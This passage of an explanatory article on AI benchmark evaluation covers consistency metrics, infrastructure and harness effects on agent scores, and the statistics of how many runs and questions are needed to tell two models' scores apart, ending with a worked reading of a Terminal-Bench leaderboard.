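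In the run that set out to search for the class, the agent guessed which file it was in and searched only that file. The guess was right, but the agent inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the task failed. In the other run, the agent searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, found the correct place and passed the tests. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite results to the early difference in wording. That is plausible, but a single pair of runs can't prove it, since the agent in the failed run had found the right file and could still have recovered.

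### Being right every time on easy questions

Pass^k is most revealing when pass@1 is close to 100%. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture with no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of one original and three close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated attempts and across a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

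Some fall is expected, because a model with a 3% chance of error on every attempt would get four in a row right only 89% of the time. The researchers also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The failures were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

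This consistency score measures sensitivity to changes in the question as well as luck. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout. A model could answer the original correctly every time and still get no credit for the family because it always fails one variant. A plain pass^k, which repeats an identical question, would give that model full marks on the original.

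### Differences that more runs do not average away

More runs bring the average closer to the true score for one setup, but they don't remove the effect of the setup on that score. In the table above, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a difference far larger than any between runs. The two programs differ in many ways. For example, nano-agent allows 500 tool calls, while R2E-Gym allows 100.

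Scores also depend on the computer the agent works on. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* described an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system had been enforcing these amounts strictly, so it shut down an agent's workspace as soon as the agent exceeded its memory, even briefly. The official leaderboard ran on a more lenient system, and its scores differed from Anthropic's.

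Anthropic then tested one Claude model under six resource limits, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same tasks and agent program. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement. Raising the limit to about three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of tasks that ended in an infrastructure error fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score barely changed because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only 1.6 percentage points, but the score rose by almost 4 points because agents were now succeeding with methods that needed more memory.

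One task asks the agent to fit a statistical model to data. Some language models first install several large software packages, which uses up the memory under a strict limit before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory. The limit therefore affects which language model scores higher, and repeating the test under the same limit would not reveal this. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points over 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless they know that the setups matched.

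In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that the benchmark's maintainers had revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, after which some tasks that no agent had solved became solvable. For version 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running tasks with generous resources and then choosing limits that did not affect the scores, and every task now has a limit of eight hours. They also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, two of them because all the latest models solved them five times out of five. They now change the first digit of the version number whenever testers need to rerun their agents, so a score on version 3.0 is not comparable with one on 4.0.

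What an agent program lets the model remember can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of running it. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves its earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in the adapted one. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

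OpenAI had argued for the adapted approach in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported results for the earlier GPT-5.6. The standard setup gives every developer's model the same conditions, while the adapted one is closer to how a customer could use this particular model. Both are reasonable to measure, but comparing GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% with another model's standard score is partly a comparison of memory systems.

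### What to state beside a score

A reader can interpret a score only if the tester gives the following details:

- the metric, including the value of *k*, and how many attempts at each question the estimate rests on
- the temperature and other sampling settings, or the fact that the provider does not let users set them
- the agent program and its version, the number of steps it allows and what it keeps from one step to the next
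- the processor, memory and time limits for each task, including both the guaranteed amount of memory and the point at which the system stops the agent
- the version of the benchmark, the number of questions the model actually attempted and how the tester counted crashes

The number of questions behind a score is easy to overlook. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* points out that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. The missing 23 tasks are worth up to 4.6 points.

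Most of this fits in a sentence or two. For one row of the table above, a tester could write, "DeepSWE-preview had a mean pass@1 of 34.4% over ten runs on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. It ran in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, with at most 100 tool calls and a context limit of 65,536 tokens." The tester would then add the version numbers and the limits on memory and time.

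## How many runs are needed, and when a difference between two scores is real

The number of runs a tester needs depends on what the score is meant to measure. If only the tested questions matter, enough reruns can make the score as precise as the tester likes. If the questions stand for a wider ability, such as competition mathematics, the choice of questions adds noise that reruns can't remove. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives two examples where only the tested questions matter: a driving test with a published list of questions, and a set of important unsolved problems. Most benchmarks are meant to measure a wider ability. Few people care whether a model can solve thirty old competition problems except as a sign of how it would do on new ones.

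### What reruns do for a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set of similar ones. With *N* questions and *R* runs, the variance of the score is then

variance of the score = ( variance of *p* + mean of *p*(1 − *p*) / *R* ) / *N*

where *p* is the success probability of a question. The first term is question noise, and it depends on how much *p* differs between questions. The second is run-to-run noise, which shrinks as *R* grows. The square root of the whole is the standard error, the typical distance between the score and the ability it estimates. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

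In the invented exam, where 10 of the 30 questions are uncertain, the variance of *p* is 0.167 and the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.083. One run has a standard error of 9.1 points, so the interval is ±17.9 points. Unlimited reruns would narrow it by only 18%, to ±14.6 points. Doubling the number of questions would narrow it by 29% with a single run.

If only these 30 questions matter, the first term drops out. The standard error is then 5.3 points with one run, 2.4 with five, and 1 with 28.

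Reruns help more when a model's result varies from run to run on more of the questions. In an example from Miller, where the success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, unlimited reruns would narrow the interval by 42%. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the limit of this narrowing on real data. They ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Unlimited reruns would narrow the median model's interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it, and the limit could be higher at the temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0 that many testers use.

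Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect of a common mistake, pooling the runs and treating every answer as a separate question. Five runs of the 30-question exam produce 150 answers, and the binomial formula, which assumes they are independent, gives a standard error of 4.1 points. The correct figure is 7.8 points for the wider ability, or 2.4 for these 30 questions alone. On the programming problems, the pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for the wider ability and 1.96 times too wide for those problems alone.

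### Whether to buy more runs or more questions

A tester with a fixed budget may have to choose between new questions and more attempts at the old ones. If a new question costs *c*_q and one attempt costs *c*_a, *N* questions with *R* runs cost *N*(*c*_q + *R* × *c*_a). Zhou and colleagues find the number of runs that gives the smallest variance for a given budget:

best *R* = √( mean of *p*(1 − *p*) / variance of *p* × *c*_q / *c*_a )

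If writing and checking an exam question costs as much as 50 attempts, the formula gives √(0.5 × 50), or 5 runs. If a question costs no more than one attempt, the formula gives at most 0.7, so the tester should run each question once and spend the rest of the budget on new questions. On the programming benchmark, five runs would be the best choice if a problem cost about as much as 88 attempts.

The exact number of runs matters little. If problems cost ten times as much, the best number of runs would be about 16, but using five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. A tester still needs at least two runs to separate the two kinds of noise, and Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs.

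### Why comparing two models is different

When two models take the same test, much of the question noise cancels in the difference between their scores. Suppose model B matches the original model, A, on the exam except that it solves each of the ten uncertain questions 60% of the time. B's true lead is 3.3 points, but with one run each, A would score higher about a quarter of the time.

A paired comparison subtracts A's average result from B's on each question, then averages these differences. Its variance has the same form as before:

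variance of the lead = ( variance of (*p*_B − *p*_A) + [ mean of *p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + mean of *p*_B(1 − *p*_B) ] / *R* ) / *N*

The difference *p*_B − *p*_A is 0.1 on ten questions and zero on the other twenty, so its variance is only 0.002. The two run-to-run terms add up to 0.163. The table compares the result with the standard error for two models tested on different sets of 30 questions.

| Runs of each model | Standard error, different questions (points) | Standard error, paired comparison (points) |
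|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| 64 | 10.6 | 1.3 |

Reruns are therefore much more useful for comparing two models than for scoring one. If each question uses as much of the budget as 50 attempts, the best number of runs is 5 for scoring model A alone and, by the same reasoning, 43 per model for comparing A with B.

Wang found a similar pattern in real results, using question-level data from many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models. In paired comparisons with several answers per question, run-to-run noise was usually larger than question noise. On MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question from each model, question noise was typically less than half the run-to-run noise. For two versions of a model in training, tested on SWE-bench Verified, question noise was about a sixth of the run-to-run noise.

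Wang's finding is compatible with that of Zhou and colleagues, who found that question noise dominates. Their 14% limit applies to one model's score, where differences in question difficulty count in full, whereas Wang examines the gap between two models, where most of those differences cancel. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points for a conventional statistical test to detect the difference from single, unpaired runs. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

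Testing two systems on the same questions cancels less of the question noise when the systems are good at different questions. The job-search company Indeed reported on its engineering blog a comparison of two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for a direct answer. It tested five small models on mathematics and biology questions, running each prompt five times. Question noise made up between almost none and 89% of the variance in the score difference. The 89% came from Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, where reasoning raised the score from 31% to 73%. Reasoning helped a lot on some questions and not at all on others, and this pattern changed little from run to run, so more runs would have barely narrowed the interval around the difference.

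Lowering the temperature can also turn run-to-run noise into question noise. On CRUXEval, which tests whether models can predict what programs do, Wang found more run-to-run noise at a temperature of 0.8 and more question noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. For this reason, Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If greedy decoding made the answer to each uncertain exam question always right or always wrong, the standard error for the wider ability would stay at 9.1 points no matter how many times the exam was rerun.

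A tester can put an interval on a paired difference with the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new questions. Software draws *N* questions at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of both models for each one, and recalculates the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Zhou and colleagues used a version of this method to compare neighbouring models in their ranking. At the 95% level, they could not tell the two models apart in 12 of the 15 pairs, including the pairs within the top three. But they also redrew the runs within each problem. In Indeed's simulations of a single score, that extra step counted the run-to-run noise twice and made the intervals too wide, so the same data might be enough to tell the models apart in a few of those 12 pairs.

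### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose a tester runs two systems *n* times each and wants to detect a true difference of *δ* points. If each system's score has a run-to-run standard deviation of *σ*, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). A conventional test counts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the systems are equal. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Setting *δ* equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

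*n* = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*² / *δ*²

Bjarnason and colleagues derive this formula. Their SWE-bench Verified study had a median *σ* of 1.5 points. At that noise level, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each system, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed.

The noise can be much larger on other benchmarks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one agent on the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench, which tests the use of software tools and has a language model grade the results. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

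| Benchmark | *σ* (points) | Runs to detect 1 point | Runs to detect 2 points | Runs to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, steadiest configuration | 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, median | 1.5 | 36 | 9 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, least steady configuration | 1.8 | 51 | 13 | 3 |
| LiveMCPBench | 5.4 | 458 | 115 | 19 |

These numbers assume that the tester already knows *σ*, and they apply only to the tested questions. Nine runs can show that one agent scores 2 points higher on these 500 tasks, but not that it would lead on 500 others. To show that, the tester needs the paired standard error, which includes question noise. Detecting model B's 3.3-point lead on the exam takes 39 runs of each model if the comparison covers only the 30 exam questions, and 81 if those questions represent a wider set.

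Miller used the same reasoning to suggest that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. In the example behind this advice, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions even without run-to-run noise. But Miller made an arithmetic error in the example, using a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models when the example's assumptions give 1/12. Correcting the error lowers the number of questions needed to about 730.

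### Estimating the noise

As with LED-BENCH, the standard deviation of three total scores is only a rough estimate of *σ*. *DecoyCount* (2026), a study of how models count objects in images, ran 18 combinations of model and condition three times each. The standard deviations ranged from 0.19 to 2.47 points, a thirteenfold difference. Even if the true noise were the same for all 18, chance alone would typically produce an eightfold or ninefold range. The study therefore pools them into one estimate of 0.70 points, which is steadier but will be too low for any model that is noisier than the rest.

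Question-level results give a more accurate estimate of *σ* than total scores from the same runs, using the formula in the previous section, *σ* = √( (pass@1 − pass^2) / *N* ). Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a correct answer. The typical error was about 22 times smaller with the question-level estimate than with an estimate from the five total scores. The advantage is smaller when fewer questions have uncertain outcomes.

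That formula assumes that chance affects each question independently, so it may not account for a change that affects a whole run, such as a different version of the model. The tester should still check whether total scores vary much more between runs than the formula predicts.

Related questions cause a similar problem for question noise, because ten variants of one problem carry less information than ten separate problems. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this with GSM-Symbolic, which generates school mathematics problems from templates. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Resampling whole templates instead of single problems helps, but with only ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score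 85% of the time.

Intervals of 1.96 standard errors are less reliable on small benchmarks, even when the questions are unrelated, because 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes an average well only when there are enough questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions for models of all ability levels. At 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller benchmarks did worse. The ordinary bootstrap also gave poor intervals.

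The normal formula fails most visibly near 0% and 100%. If a model answers all 30 questions correctly in one run, the formula gives 100% ± 0. The Wilson interval, an alternative that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 89% to 100%. It is designed for one answer per question, so a tester should not apply it to pooled runs. For comparing two models on a small benchmark, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that accounts for both models answering the same questions, and provide code for it.

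### Reading one leaderboard

The leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, now archived, ranked Claude Fable 5 second with 83.8% ± 2.3 and GPT-5.5 third with 83.2% ± 2.2. Each model ran in its developer's agent program on the same 89 command-line tasks. Terminal-Bench's own site listed them in the opposite order, with GPT-5.5 at 83.4% and Claude at 83.1%.

Snorkel AI describes the ± figures on the preceding version of the benchmark as 95% confidence intervals. The submission instructions specify five attempts at each task. With 89 tasks, five attempts at each and a score near 84%, a 95% interval that included question noise would be at least ±3.4, even if every task were equally difficult. The published ±2.3 must therefore exclude question noise. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench researchers for this omission. If ±2.3 is the run-to-run part, including question noise would widen Claude's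 interval to about ±6.1.

The published intervals are still correct for someone who wants to know how many of these 89 tasks an agent can solve. A company whose work closely resembled the tasks might reasonably ask that. But most people read the leaderboard as a measure of how well agents handle command-line work in general, and the intervals are too narrow for that.

Claude's lead of 0.6 points is too small to distinguish from chance on either reading. For these tasks alone, combining the two intervals gives the difference an uncertainty of √(2.3² + 2.2²), or ±3.2 points. Confirming a true lead of 0.6 points would take nearly 290 runs of each system.

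GPT-6 Astra, in first place with 87.4% ± 1.8, probably solves more of these 89 tasks than Claude, even though their intervals overlap. Its lead is 3.6 points, which is larger than the ±2.9 uncertainty of the difference. The totals and their intervals don't show whether it would also lead on new tasks, because that depends on how the two systems' results compare task by task.
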